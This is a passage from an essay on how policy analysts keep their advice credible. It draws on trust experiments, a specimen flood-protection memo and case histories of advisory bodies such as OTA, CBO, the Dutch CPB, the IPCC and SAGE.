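Suppose the town's analyst has drawn up her table and thinks the town should install sirens before it considers anything bigger. Pielke objects only to advocates who hide their advocacy, so by his standard she may recommend the sirens if she does so openly. But she may worry that councillors who want a levee will stop believing her figures once they know her view. Researchers have tested whether advocacy damages credibility, mostly for scientists who speak to the public.

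### Does stating a view cost trust?

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The researchers varied what the post said and published their results in 2017. One of them describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, Wilson lost no credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. He lost some only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

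Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger loss of trust. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and showed half of them a summary of the scientific journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the gap between Trump and Biden supporters who hadn't read about it. Trust in the journal's impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Zhang then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 37 percent of the Trump supporters who had read about the design asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement.

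Trump supporters also became slightly less trusting of American scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust in the journal hardly rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate. The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. They seem to have learned something about the journal, not just been irritated by a reminder of politics. Zhang measured trust only once, right after people read the message, so the effect may have faded.

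Surveys suggest that most people don't mind scientists taking sides on policy. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people, and only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies. But the question didn't name a policy. Someone who agreed may have been picturing a scientist who supports what they support, and might feel differently about Dr. Wilson's nuclear plants.

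I think the studies disagree mainly because Wilson backed policies, while *Nature* backed a candidate. Zhang offers a similar explanation, that telling people how to vote is stronger advocacy than telling them which policy would work. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* (2026), Pielke puts more weight on who is speaking. He argues that individual scientists may say what they like, but that a journal or an academy claims to serve everybody and loses more by taking sides. He reports three new experiments by Syropoulos and colleagues, with 6,281 participants, on scientific journals' endorsements in 2020 and 2024. Reading the endorsements lowered trust in science among moderates as well as conservatives, and made little difference to liberals.

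Those experiments fit both explanations, because the speakers were institutions and the subject was an election. Other evidence suggests that the subject matters more. Pielke cites research on academics' social media in which individual scientists seemed less credible when their posts were more intensely political. By contrast, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a 2025 experiment, described an environmental scientist who joined a climate protest, either a legal march or civil disobedience. Neither kind of protest seemed to affect people's trust in him or in environmental scientists generally.

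Individuals can also damage an institution's credibility. In the early 1980s, Frank Press was president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Pielke later asked him why the academy had never studied President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Press said that roughly 60 percent of its members had signed a petition against the plan as private citizens, so politicians would have dismissed even a report by a balanced committee.

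How an adviser states a view also affects trust. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) ran experiments on three German disputes: closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves that enter residential areas. Participants read a news item in which a scientist recommended one side or the other. In some versions the scientist spoke as an "epistocrat", someone who thinks the knowledgeable should rule, and claimed that research proved the policy right. In others the scientist offered the research as one argument and admitted that it covered only part of the problem. Participants trusted the second kind of scientist more, mainly when they disagreed with the recommendation.

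Post and Bienzeisler call the second scientist an honest broker, but by Pielke's definitions this is an open issue advocate, since the scientist still recommends a single policy. That makes the result more useful to the town's analyst, because it suggests that she can recommend sirens to a councillor who wants a levee and lose less trust if she doesn't pretend that hydrology requires sirens. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, similarly found that people trusted a scientist more when the description made the scientist sound humble. Neither study shows that an analyst can recommend a policy without losing any trust, because every scientist in the German experiments recommended one.

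These experiments suggest that an analyst can safely say more about sirens than about the mayor's re-election, but the results may not apply to a council. The participants met a stranger once, on a screen, and had nothing to lose by trusting or distrusting them. Councillors will read the analyst's reports for years and can cut her budget. None of the experiments included an adviser who hid a preference and was found out, which is the risk she would run by keeping quiet.

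### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Analysts often leave out their doubts because they expect to look incompetent if they admit them, which is one source of the "incredible certitude" that Manski complained of. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that expectation in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

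Over the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence also lowered trust in the people who had produced the number, by 0.21, but the range had almost no effect on trust in them. When the subject was migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the range in the same way as everyone else.

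The researchers then persuaded the BBC to vary a live news story. Some readers were told that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, and others that it had risen to an estimated 3.9 percent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who had seen the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it just as much.

In the spring of 2020, an overlapping team repeated the test with COVID statistics, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023). They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence again lowered trust more. A second experiment, with 2,309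 people in Britain, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range from 371 to 1,081, and even this wide range didn't significantly reduce trust. But ranges never increased trust either, so an analyst shouldn't expect to gain trust by giving one. Kerr and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which giving a COVID forecast as a range reduced trust in scientists.

For the analyst, this means writing "2 percent, but possibly as low as 1" instead of "flood estimates are uncertain". She should keep the central figure if she has one, because in one of the 2020 experiments a range lowered trust only when it appeared without a central figure. She also needs to explain what the range means for the decision. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range without comment, people didn't see the number as less certain. A council could easily read "1 to 2 percent" as a small technical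 detail, even though whether the levee or the warning system is cheaper depends on where the true figure falls in that range.

When readers learn that a number is unreliable, they should rely on it less, so some loss of trust is healthy. The analyst wants the council to trust each figure about as much as the evidence for it warrants.

### Before the results come in

An analyst is freest to change the method before anyone knows which option the analysis will favour. Once a mayor has seen that a levee comes out ahead, for example, every proposal to change the method will look like an argument for or against the levee.

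The analyst should first get the question and the list of options agreed, preferably in writing and with someone other than the mayor. This makes it harder for anyone to change the question unnoticed to suit the answer. If the council asked in June which option costs least, and the study finds in September that sirens do, the mayor can still say that jobs matter more than cost. But everyone can see that he has raised a new consideration, and the analyst can compare all four options on jobs.

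She should settle on her method at the same time. The 73 teams that got different answers about immigration from the same data show how much room an analyst has to choose a method after seeing its results. Before starting, she can write down which river records she will use, how many years of damage she will count and what interest rate she will apply. Many of the trust researchers did this too. Zhang announced a plan to collect 4,000 responses, but the survey company delivered 4,260. Zhang reported the difference, analysed the responses both ways and got virtually identical results.

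A plan like this shouldn't stop an analyst from correcting a mistake. If she discovers that somebody moved the river gauge in 1990, she should adjust the records, say that she did, and give the totals with and without the adjustment. The plan is also less useful if she already knows the data well, because an analyst who has worked in the town for ten years can probably guess which records favour the levee.

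The list of options should include the one the client least wants to see. Otherwise the preferred option may win because its only serious rival is missing, as the stricter standard was from EPA's mercury study. Dudley and colleagues also warn readers about "straw-man alternatives", which are included only to be rejected. If the client has a good reason to rule an option out, the analyst can print it. For example, the report can say that the mayor excluded a buyout because he won't break up the neighbourhood, so that residents who disagree know to take it up with him.

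### Asking experts better questions

Analysts depend on other experts, and can mislead themselves by how they question them. William Sutherland and Mark Burgman, who study conservation and risk, made eight suggestions in *Nature* for questioning experts. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they say that experts tend to overestimate their own objectivity, and that highly regarded experts are often no better at making judgements than novices.

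Their first remedy is to ask precise questions. "How many diseased animals are there in the area?" is ambiguous because one expert may count animals that have recovered and another may not. "How often does the river flood?" is also ambiguous, since a hydrologist might count every time the water reaches a field. The town's analyst should ask how often the water will enter the houses. The analyst should also ask what the lowest and highest plausible figures are, how confident the hydrologist is that the truth lies between them, and what would explain a very different answer. Answering these questions makes it harder for experts to drift towards whatever the group already believes.

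Sutherland and Burgman also recommend consulting diverse groups instead of a single authority, and not being "starstruck" by the most assertive member. They say age, qualifications and experience don't reveal who predicts well, so the only way to find out is to test people. The town can't test a hydrologist on a flood that comes once in fifty years, but it can ask three hydrologists to predict the river's height every week through the spring and see who comes closest. Someone who is good at predicting weekly heights might still be bad at predicting rare floods.

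On a stricter view than Pielke's, experts should supply estimates and predictions but not tell decision-makers what to do, because recommending a course of action assumes that the expert shares the decision-maker's values. This is a sensible default for a hydrologist, whose knowledge of rivers gives her no special insight into what a neighbourhood is worth. It works less well for an analyst whose council has asked for a recommendation, because if she refuses, the council may ask someone with fewer scruples.

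### What to put in the report

Once the totals are ready, the analyst should work out what would reverse the ranking, so that a narrow win doesn't look decisive. At a 2 percent chance of flooding, the levee beats the warning system by $3 million, but it stops being cheaper below 1.7 percent. That threshold assumes the levee costs $18 million to build. Each extra million raises it by 0.1 percentage points, so a $3 million overrun would eliminate the levee's advantage at 2 percent. The transport projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied overran by an average of 28 percent. Levees may differ, but an overrun of that size would add $5 million.

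Ranges belong in the report for the same reason, and they also keep an analyst from hiding caution inside a number. The hydrologist from another state preferred 2 percent because underestimating a flood could cost lives. Dudley and colleagues are wary of estimates that lean towards safety, because the adjustments multiply. If the hydrologist raises the chance of a flood by half to be safe, an engineer does the same with the share of houses that would flood, and an economist does the same with the damage to each house, the expected loss comes out 3.4 times too high. Dudley and colleagues prefer an unbiased central estimate with a range around it. The council can then decide how cautious to be and apply that caution only once.

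The analyst should also present her findings separately from her recommendation, so that a reader who rejects the recommendation can still use the findings. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, a 2025 checklist for research that makes policy recommendations, covers whether the authors disclosed their aims and limitations, connected each recommendation clearly to a finding and avoided emotive language. For example, calling a flood zone "a death trap" presents a recommendation as a description, whereas "the river could enter 200 bedrooms" may be accurate.

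Finally, somebody who wants a different answer should read the draft while there is still time to change it. The analyst's friends will check her arithmetic, but an engineer who works for the levee builders will look for the assumption that weakens the case for levees. The critic may be biased, and the analyst doesn't have to accept every objection. If she prints the ones she rejects, with her reasons, readers can judge them. A small town may have to pay for such a review, since the builders have an engineer available and the farmers downstream don't.

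The guide to impact analyses by Dudley and colleagues is for readers, but an analyst can use its ten tips to find the holes in a draft before anyone else does. Here they are with a question that a councillor might ask about the levee:

| Tip | Question for the levee study |
|---|---|
| Core problem | Are we trying to protect the houses or the people in them? |
| Alternatives | Did anyone work out the cost of raising the houses? |
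| Baseline | What will the owners do if we do nothing? |
| Increments | Is each stretch of the levee worth its own cost? |
| Uncertainty | Which option wins if floods are half as likely? |
| Transparency | Could another engineer repeat the sums from what is printed here? |
| Benefits | How much of the benefit comes from preventing floods, and how much from something else? |
| Costs | Does the $18 million include land and upkeep? |
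| Distribution | Who pays, and whose fields get the water? |
| Symmetrical treatment | Do the costs and the benefits cover the same fifty years, and do both come with ranges? |

A determined analyst could answer all ten questions and still favour the levee in ways nobody thought to ask about, but doing so would take much more work than leaving out the 1 percent totals.

### A specimen memo

The council has asked the town's analyst for a recommendation as well as a comparison. She might write something like this (all figures are illustrative).

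> To the town council: flood protection for the 200 low-lying homes
>
> You asked which option costs least over fifty years. You approved the options and the method in June, before I had calculated any totals. I knew at the time that the mayor had promised a levee.
>
> The table shows the fifty-year totals in millions of dollars.
>
> | Option | 2 percent chance of a flood each year, no interest | 1 percent chance, no interest | 2 percent chance, 3 percent interest |
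> |---|---|---|---|
> | Levee | 23.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
> | Buyout | 42.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
> | Warning system | 26.0 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
> | Do nothing | 30.0 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
>
> The river records fit both 1 percent and 2 percent. The levee is cheapest only in the first column. Even there, the warning system becomes cheaper if the chance of a flood is below 1.7 percent, if construction goes more than $3 million over budget, if the extra water costs the farms downstream more than $60,000 a year, or if you apply an interest rate above about 0.7 percent.
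>
> These totals leave out upkeep, deaths and the value of the neighbourhood. The buyout costs most in every column and does most to save lives.
>
> The levee builders' engineer read a draft and thinks I am too hopeful that people will leave when a siren sounds at night. I have no local evidence either way.
>
> I recommend installing the warning system, holding a drill at night, and then deciding about the levee. I am assuming that the town can live with flooded houses if the people get out. If you disagree, you can reject my recommendation and still use the table.

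The mayor can read this memo and still build the levee. He might say that people's homes shouldn't flood every few decades, and that the town should pay extra to prevent it. But it would be harder for him to say that the figures left him no choice.

People can also misuse the memo by quoting it selectively. The builders can cite only the first column, and the taxpayers' league only the second. The analyst can make this a little harder by keeping both columns in one table with the conditions right underneath, but she can't prevent it.

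### When someone asks for a different finding

Suppose the mayor reads a draft and tells the analyst to remove the 1 percent column. She should first ask why. If he says the low estimate relies on a faulty gauge, he may be right, and she should check. If he says his opponents will use the column against him, that reason would apply even if the column were accurate. Jonathan Powell's objection to the Iraq dossier and Joe Kent's to the Venezuela memo were of this second kind.

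If the reason is bad, she has several choices, and can combine some of them:

- She can record her dissent, by asking for the instruction in writing and filing the full table with a dated note. This costs her little and preserves the evidence, but the council may vote without ever seeing the file.
- She can refuse, and tell the mayor to publish the shorter table under his own name. That keeps her name off a misleading report. The mayor may then give the job to a colleague who won't argue.
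- She can resign. If she leaves without explaining why, the public learns nothing, and the office loses the person who was most likely to object next time.
- She can disclose the missing column to the council or a newspaper. This is the only choice that is sure to get the figures to people outside the office before the vote. It may also break the law or a duty of confidence, and it will make the next mayor wary of showing drafts to analysts.

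How much each of these would cost her depends partly on what protection the law gives to officials who dissent.

Two scholars argued about this choice after the invasion of Iraq. Karen Baehler thought President Bush's best advisers should have concentrated on arguments that "could be vetted in public", testing them and setting out their strengths and weaknesses. She thought this probably wouldn't have changed the decision but would have left an honest record for historians. Gregory (2005), in *Politics, Power and Public Policy-making*, replied that an adviser who knew the real reasons for the war and spent the time polishing more presentable ones would be helping to deceive the public. He quotes Brian Chapman's warning from 1959 that "neutrality in public office tends in the end to moral corruption".

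Gregory's objection is strongest when the adviser knows that the public reasons are false. Most advisers only suspect it, and they can be wrong about other people's motives. If Bush's advisers believed that Iraq had weapons, as many officials did, they were right to test the public case, and more testing might have helped.

But Gregory is right that an honest record isn't always enough. In the 1980s, New Zealand's government quickly pushed through radical economic reforms. Baehler admired the advice behind them, and officials published much of it. Gregory answers that the speed of the reforms left the public little chance to debate the advice, so it was "democratically sterile". Similarly, a dissent that the town's analyst puts in a file would be of little use to councillors voting on Tuesday.

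Gregory says that no code of professional conduct can necessarily prescribe what an adviser should do. Some advisers will resign and speak out, some will do as they are told and say nothing, and others will choose something in between. He thinks the choice depends on the circumstances and is ultimately a moral one for each individual, although he sees great virtue in resigning publicly because it leaves a record.

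A professional code can forbid an analyst to print a number she knows is false, and it gives her something to cite when her employer asks for one. But employers seldom need a false number. The mayor wants her to drop a column, and a competent analyst could defend the table without it. A rule strict enough to forbid that would also forbid a lot of ordinary editing, and a looser rule would leave the decision to her. No code can tell her how sure she must be of the mayor's motives, or how much of her family's income to risk over a missing column. That also depends on the stakes, since it would be reasonable to accept a risk over a war that one wouldn't accept over a levee.

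When the analyst settles on her method in June, she can at least decide which changes she would refuse to make in September. Deciding later is harder because people tend to defend what they have already gone along with, and each small deletion makes the next one easier to accept.

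## Which institutional rules keep analysis useful?

If the town's analyst has to choose between a misleading table and her salary, it's partly because the council has no rule against putting her in that position. Governments have tried several kinds of rules to make such pressure rarer or easier to resist:

| Rule | What it would mean in the town | Where governments have tried it | Kind of evidence |
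|---|---|---|---|
| Make analysts serve rivals at once | The mayor and the opposition hire the analyst together | Two offices of the US Congress | A comparison of two cases |
| Give all sides the same assumptions | Every candidate's flood plan uses the same river forecast | Dutch election costings | One country's record, and interviews |
| Require balance and openness | A flood panel includes both sides and meets in public | US advisory committees | Separate court cases |
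| Protect advisers who disagree | The mayor can't dismiss the analyst for printing the 1 percent column | British drug advisers, US intelligence analysts | Single cases and testimony |
| Forbid recommendations | A panel describes the levee but doesn't recommend it | UN climate reports, British emergency advice | Case histories and a public inquiry |
| Hire an independent body | A university does the study | US National Academies | One continuing dispute |

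Governments don't adopt such rules at random, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the experiments with Brazilian mayors. Much of it also comes from people who worked in these bodies or clashed with them.

### Two offices that served both parties

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, OTA produced nearly 800 reports, all at the request of congressional committees, and delivered each one to Congress and the public at the same time. A committee chair who disliked a report therefore couldn't withhold it from the public.

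In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that whether experts lose their neutrality as they get closer to politicians depends on the institution they work in. Experts who work for a president have one client and do well by helping that client win. The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for congressional committees whose members wanted opposite things, and either party could help to cut the office's budget. Telling one party what it wanted to hear could antagonize the other, so neutrality was the staff's safest strategy, whatever they privately thought.

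OTA had to learn this strategy. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts that one early director lasted less than a year because Congress didn't like where he was taking the office. His successor, John Gibbons, kept it out of controversy as far as he could. By 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, could report that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because of "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

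In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect missile shield in space was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused after outside reviewers examined it.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on September 30, 1995. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary 1995), in the *New York Times*, described OTA as widely praised for its impartial advice but little known to the public. Cato Unbound calls it an easy choice for the budget cutters and quotes Bimber's explanation that its role "was not as well formalized or institutionalized" as those of similar congressional agencies. No law required Congress to wait for an OTA report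 before voting. The office had made few enemies by staying neutral, but its neutrality also gave few members a reason to save it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created two years after OTA, survived the same election. The leaders of the two houses appoint its director to a four-year term and are supposed to choose without regard to party. Congress's budget rules depend on CBO's estimates of what bills will cost, so even a majority that is furious with CBO needs someone to produce them. CBO also comes about as close to Pielke's honest broker as a government office has. Its first director, Alice Rivlin, decided that it would not recommend policies, and it instead publishes long lists of ways to reduce the deficit, with an estimate and the main arguments for and against each.

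Both parties have attacked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). In 1994 it angered the Clinton administration by deciding that the compulsory premiums in the president's health plan belonged in the federal budget. In 2014 it estimated that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment by about 500,000 jobs, which President Obama's economists disputed. In 2017, 116 House members voted to eliminate the division that prepares its cost estimates, but 309 voted to keep it. In 2025 President Trump's White House accused CBO of bias over its estimates for his tax and spending law, though the director, Phillip Swagel, was a Republican who had worked for George W. Bush.

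The fight over that law also showed how legislators can get around a neutral office without closing it. CBO estimated that the law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans chose a different baseline, which assumed Congress would extend expiring tax cuts anyway, so the extension appeared to cost nothing and the law appeared to reduce deficits. CBO published estimates on both baselines, but the Senate decided which one counted under its rules.

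The comparison between OTA and CBO supports Bimber's point about formal roles, since both offices served the same Congress and had a reputation for neutrality. But it covers only two offices, which differed in other ways, such as size and subject. A formal role also encourages the false precision that Manski complained about, because Congress needs one number for its rules. Some lawmakers try to revive OTA every couple of years, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). Since 2019, a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done some of OTA's former work.

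### The Dutch parties and their common forecast

CBO analyzes bills that politicians have already written, while the CPB, a Dutch government institute of economists, analyzes party programmes before elections. It has done so since 1986, when three parties took part. *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (CPB, 2025; roughly "choices mapped") examined the plans of ten parties for the October 2025 election.

Every party's plan starts from the same economic forecast, so a party can't pay for a tax cut by predicting a boom. CPB also asks the parties what they mean, so one that promises "better care for the elderly" has to say how many more nurses it would pay for. *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* describes turning political intentions into concrete measures as one of the main benefits of the exercise.

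The parties take part voluntarily. They gain a figure that voters and journalists are more likely to believe than the party's own, and if a party stays out, its opponents can suggest that its sums don't add up. No party wins a majority in the Netherlands, so common figures probably also help when several parties have to negotiate a government.

The penalty for not taking part isn't large, however. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom stayed out in 2023 and won the most seats. Two of its three coalition partners, NSC and BBB, had also stayed out. Those two took part for the first time in 2025, while Wilders's party stayed out again and tied for the most seats.

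Parties that do take part can write their plans to suit the model. Extra spending on primary schools adds to the budget within the four years of a parliament, but the pupils won't earn higher wages until much later. A party that wants a good budget figure has a reason to spend the money on something else. CPB also assesses the measures that parties submit, not the manifestos they publish, so a party can submit a more careful plan than the one it campaigns on. The timetable in CPB's *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) included a meeting with each party about its package, and a report to each party on its budget six weeks before publication. These contacts help CPB understand a plan, but the parties must also learn from them which measures improve their results in the model.

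CPB's results omit some effects. In 2023 CPB left out measures worth less than €200 million, twice the limit it had used in 2021 (CPB, 2023). *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA*, an opinion piece in Wynia's Week, makes a more serious objection, that CPB assumes the same underlying economic growth trend for every party. The results therefore don't show whether a party's policies would raise or lower long-run growth. This is a real gap, but to set a separate trend for each party, CPB would have to decide which taxes and subsidies affect growth most, which is much of what the parties disagree about.

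A common forecast makes plans comparable, but the forecast can still be wrong. If every candidate in the town had to use a 2 percent chance of flooding and the true figure was 1 percent, all their plans would contain the same mistake, and no candidate would have much reason to point it out.

Politicians also quote the results selectively. In October 2025, *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau* (Jaspers, 2025) described a television appearance by Frans Timmermans, leader of the main left-wing alliance. Timmermans said that a rival's programme would push more than 150,000 people into poverty by 2030, while his own would lift 170,000 out. The figures were worth quoting because a neutral institute had produced them, but such forecasts depend on many assumptions, which are hard to explain on a talk show.

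The evidence that the costings improve Dutch politics is mostly testimony. Overvest, Meijerink and Messelin interviewed people about the 2021 edition for CPB's own evaluation, *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025*. The parties praised the institute's expertise, and the researchers concluded that the costing gave useful insight into the parties' priorities, though some interviewees found the long-term indicators of limited use. Britain's official forecaster, by contrast, is allowed to analyze only the government's policies. In 2013 Labour asked for it to check the opposition's plans too, but the government refused.

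### Balance and open meetings by law

The Dutch rules work only on parties that agree to them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups of outsiders that advise US agencies, whether or not the agency agrees. Each committee must have a charter and members whose points of view are "fairly balanced". It must announce its meetings, generally hold them in public and make its records available. The law also requires officials to keep the people who appoint a committee from improperly influencing its advice.

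Presidents of both parties have avoided these duties by keeping outsiders formally off the committee. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that Hillary Clinton, who led her husband's health care task force, counted as a government official for this purpose, so the task force itself could meet in private. In 2005 the same court let Vice President Cheney's energy task force keep its records private, because the industry representatives who allegedly took part had no vote. Judges have disagreed about whether a court can decide what "fairly balanced" means.

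The lawsuit over the Climate Working Group shows how little a court may be able to repair once a committee has reported. The group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* (Smith, 2026). The plaintiffs wanted its records in time to use them in their comments on EPA's proposal. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judge did not consider missing that chance an irreparable injury. The government shutdown then halted the case in October, and the records weren't due until three months after EPA stopped taking comments.

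The law may still deter officials from setting up unbalanced groups. Court cases can't show how often that happens, because nobody sees the committees that officials decided not to form.

### Protecting advisers who disagree

Balanced membership has limited use if a minister can dismiss members for what they say. David Nutt, one of the two scientists whose drug classification the home secretary had sidelined, later chaired the British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In 2008 the government decided to move cannabis into a more serious legal class, against the council's advice. In a lecture published in October 2009, Nutt criticized that decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him the next day.

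Johnson said that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". This objection has some merit, since ministers may stop treating a committee's reports as neutral if its chair is campaigning on the subject. But much of the lecture was about how harmful different drugs are, the question the government had appointed Nutt to help answer. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

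Scientists responded by drafting principles for the treatment of independent advisers, and in 2010 the government added a version to the code of conduct for ministers. Advisers may publish their research and talk to the press, as long as they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally discuss it with the chair first. The principles also say that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust, and a minister in Johnson's position could probably still cite that clause.

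Since then, ministers have continued to reject the council's advice, as they are entitled to. In 2023 the council advised against bringing nitrous oxide under the main drug law, but the government did so anyway. The public could read the advice, and nobody lost a post over it. But the pressure may have moved to appointments, because a rule that protects sitting members gives ministers more reason to be careful about who joins. In 2019 ministers blocked a candidate for the council after officials had looked through her social media posts, and Alex Stevens, a criminologist on the council, resigned in protest.

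The United States tried to protect its intelligence analysts after the failure over Iraq's weapons. A 2004 law and later directives require them to keep their judgments independent of political considerations, to separate evidence from assumptions, to state how uncertain they are and to consider alternatives. The law also provides for an analytic ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints about politicization and can start an inquiry.

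In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported on how the agencies had handled foreign interference in the 2020 election. Analysts working on Russia had complained that managers were slow to pass on their findings. He also found that some analysts working on China seemed reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies. It is a good sign that the office criticized both managers and analysts. But Zulauf reported two months after the election, and an ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. The same law was in force in 2025 when Gabbard dismissed the two officials responsible for the Venezuela memo.

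People who have held these jobs tend to stress character as well as rules. Robert Hutchings, the former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, held himself accountable for "telling truth to power" and for protecting the people under him so that they could do the same. Pielke, who quotes him, concludes that only strong leadership can counter harmful politicization. This view is plausible, though Hutchings has reason to think well of leaders like himself. But relying on a strong leader leaves analysts exposed if an administration can remove that leader, as Gabbard removed Michael Collins.

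### Relevant to policy, but not prescribing it

Another way to reduce conflict is to forbid advisers to recommend anything. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, says its reports are relevant to policy but never prescribe it. Its authors may say what it would take to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, but not that governments should do it. Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so any country that sees a recommendation in it can object.

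Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy. Bruce Smith, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, explained the charge as building in assumptions that point towards particular policies while claiming to offer only science. Smith thought it fair to ask advocates to be open, but noted that Pielke's own remedy is a broadly based committee and suggested that the IPCC already is one.

A committee's members can come from every continent and still share an assumption. Many scenarios in which the world meets its climate targets rely on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Reporting those scenarios doesn't prescribe a policy, but a minister who doesn't notice the assumption may think the targets are easier to reach than they are, and may not ask about other policies.

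Having governments approve the summary doesn't solve this, and it lets them influence the content themselves. In 2014 governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Some feared the figures would hurt their position in negotiations. The figures stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. Avoiding recommendations hasn't kept every government's support either. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

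All of this evidence comes from individual episodes. They show that both authors and governments can influence a report even when it makes no recommendations, but they don't show whether a panel allowed to make recommendations would do better.

### SAGE and "following the science"

Britain applied a similar rule under much more pressure. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives ministers scientific advice in a crisis but doesn't make policy. It met 105 times about Covid-19 between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to the public inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025).

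Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that SAGE worked well and gave high-quality advice, but found weaknesses in how it recruited scientists, received questions and communicated its answers. According to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the government also limited the value of SAGE's advice by not stating its objectives clearly. If ministers don't say whether they want to keep hospitals from overflowing or to keep infections as low as possible, scientists can't know which measures to compare. Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE, told the inquiry that officials got better at asking questions after the government simplified its committees in May 2020.

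Ministers often said they were "following the science", a phrase that expresses the linear model. In a passage reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the inquiry found that this phrase misled the public into thinking that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice. Ministers also received economic and social advice, but the public couldn't see much of it. People who hated the lockdowns blamed the advisers they had heard about, and the inquiry thought the false impression may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts suffered.

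Ministers didn't always do what their scientists advised during the Covid pandemic. In the autumn of 2020, the UK government imposed only weak restrictions in England despite warnings. The Welsh government was advised on October 5 that it needed further restrictions, but waited until October 23 to impose them. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks of restrictions when their advisers wanted six. Elected politicians may make these decisions, but they can't then attribute them to science.

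SAGE also served some governments better than others. Northern Ireland got no invitation to the first meeting, and Wales's went to an adviser who stayed away because health wasn't part of his job. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, set up a separate advisory group, partly because her ministers couldn't question SAGE's scientists directly. Scotland's chief medical officer attended only eight of that group's 40 meetings in 2020. The distance between analysts and decision-makers that Kent and Kendall argued over was a practical problem here, one that could arise even without anyone trying to protect their neutrality.

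Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, Michael McBride, helped to run the health department and was also supposed to advise the whole government. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it could seem as though he was wearing "two hats". The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, doubted that he could keep the department's interests out of his advice, and recommended making the post independent.

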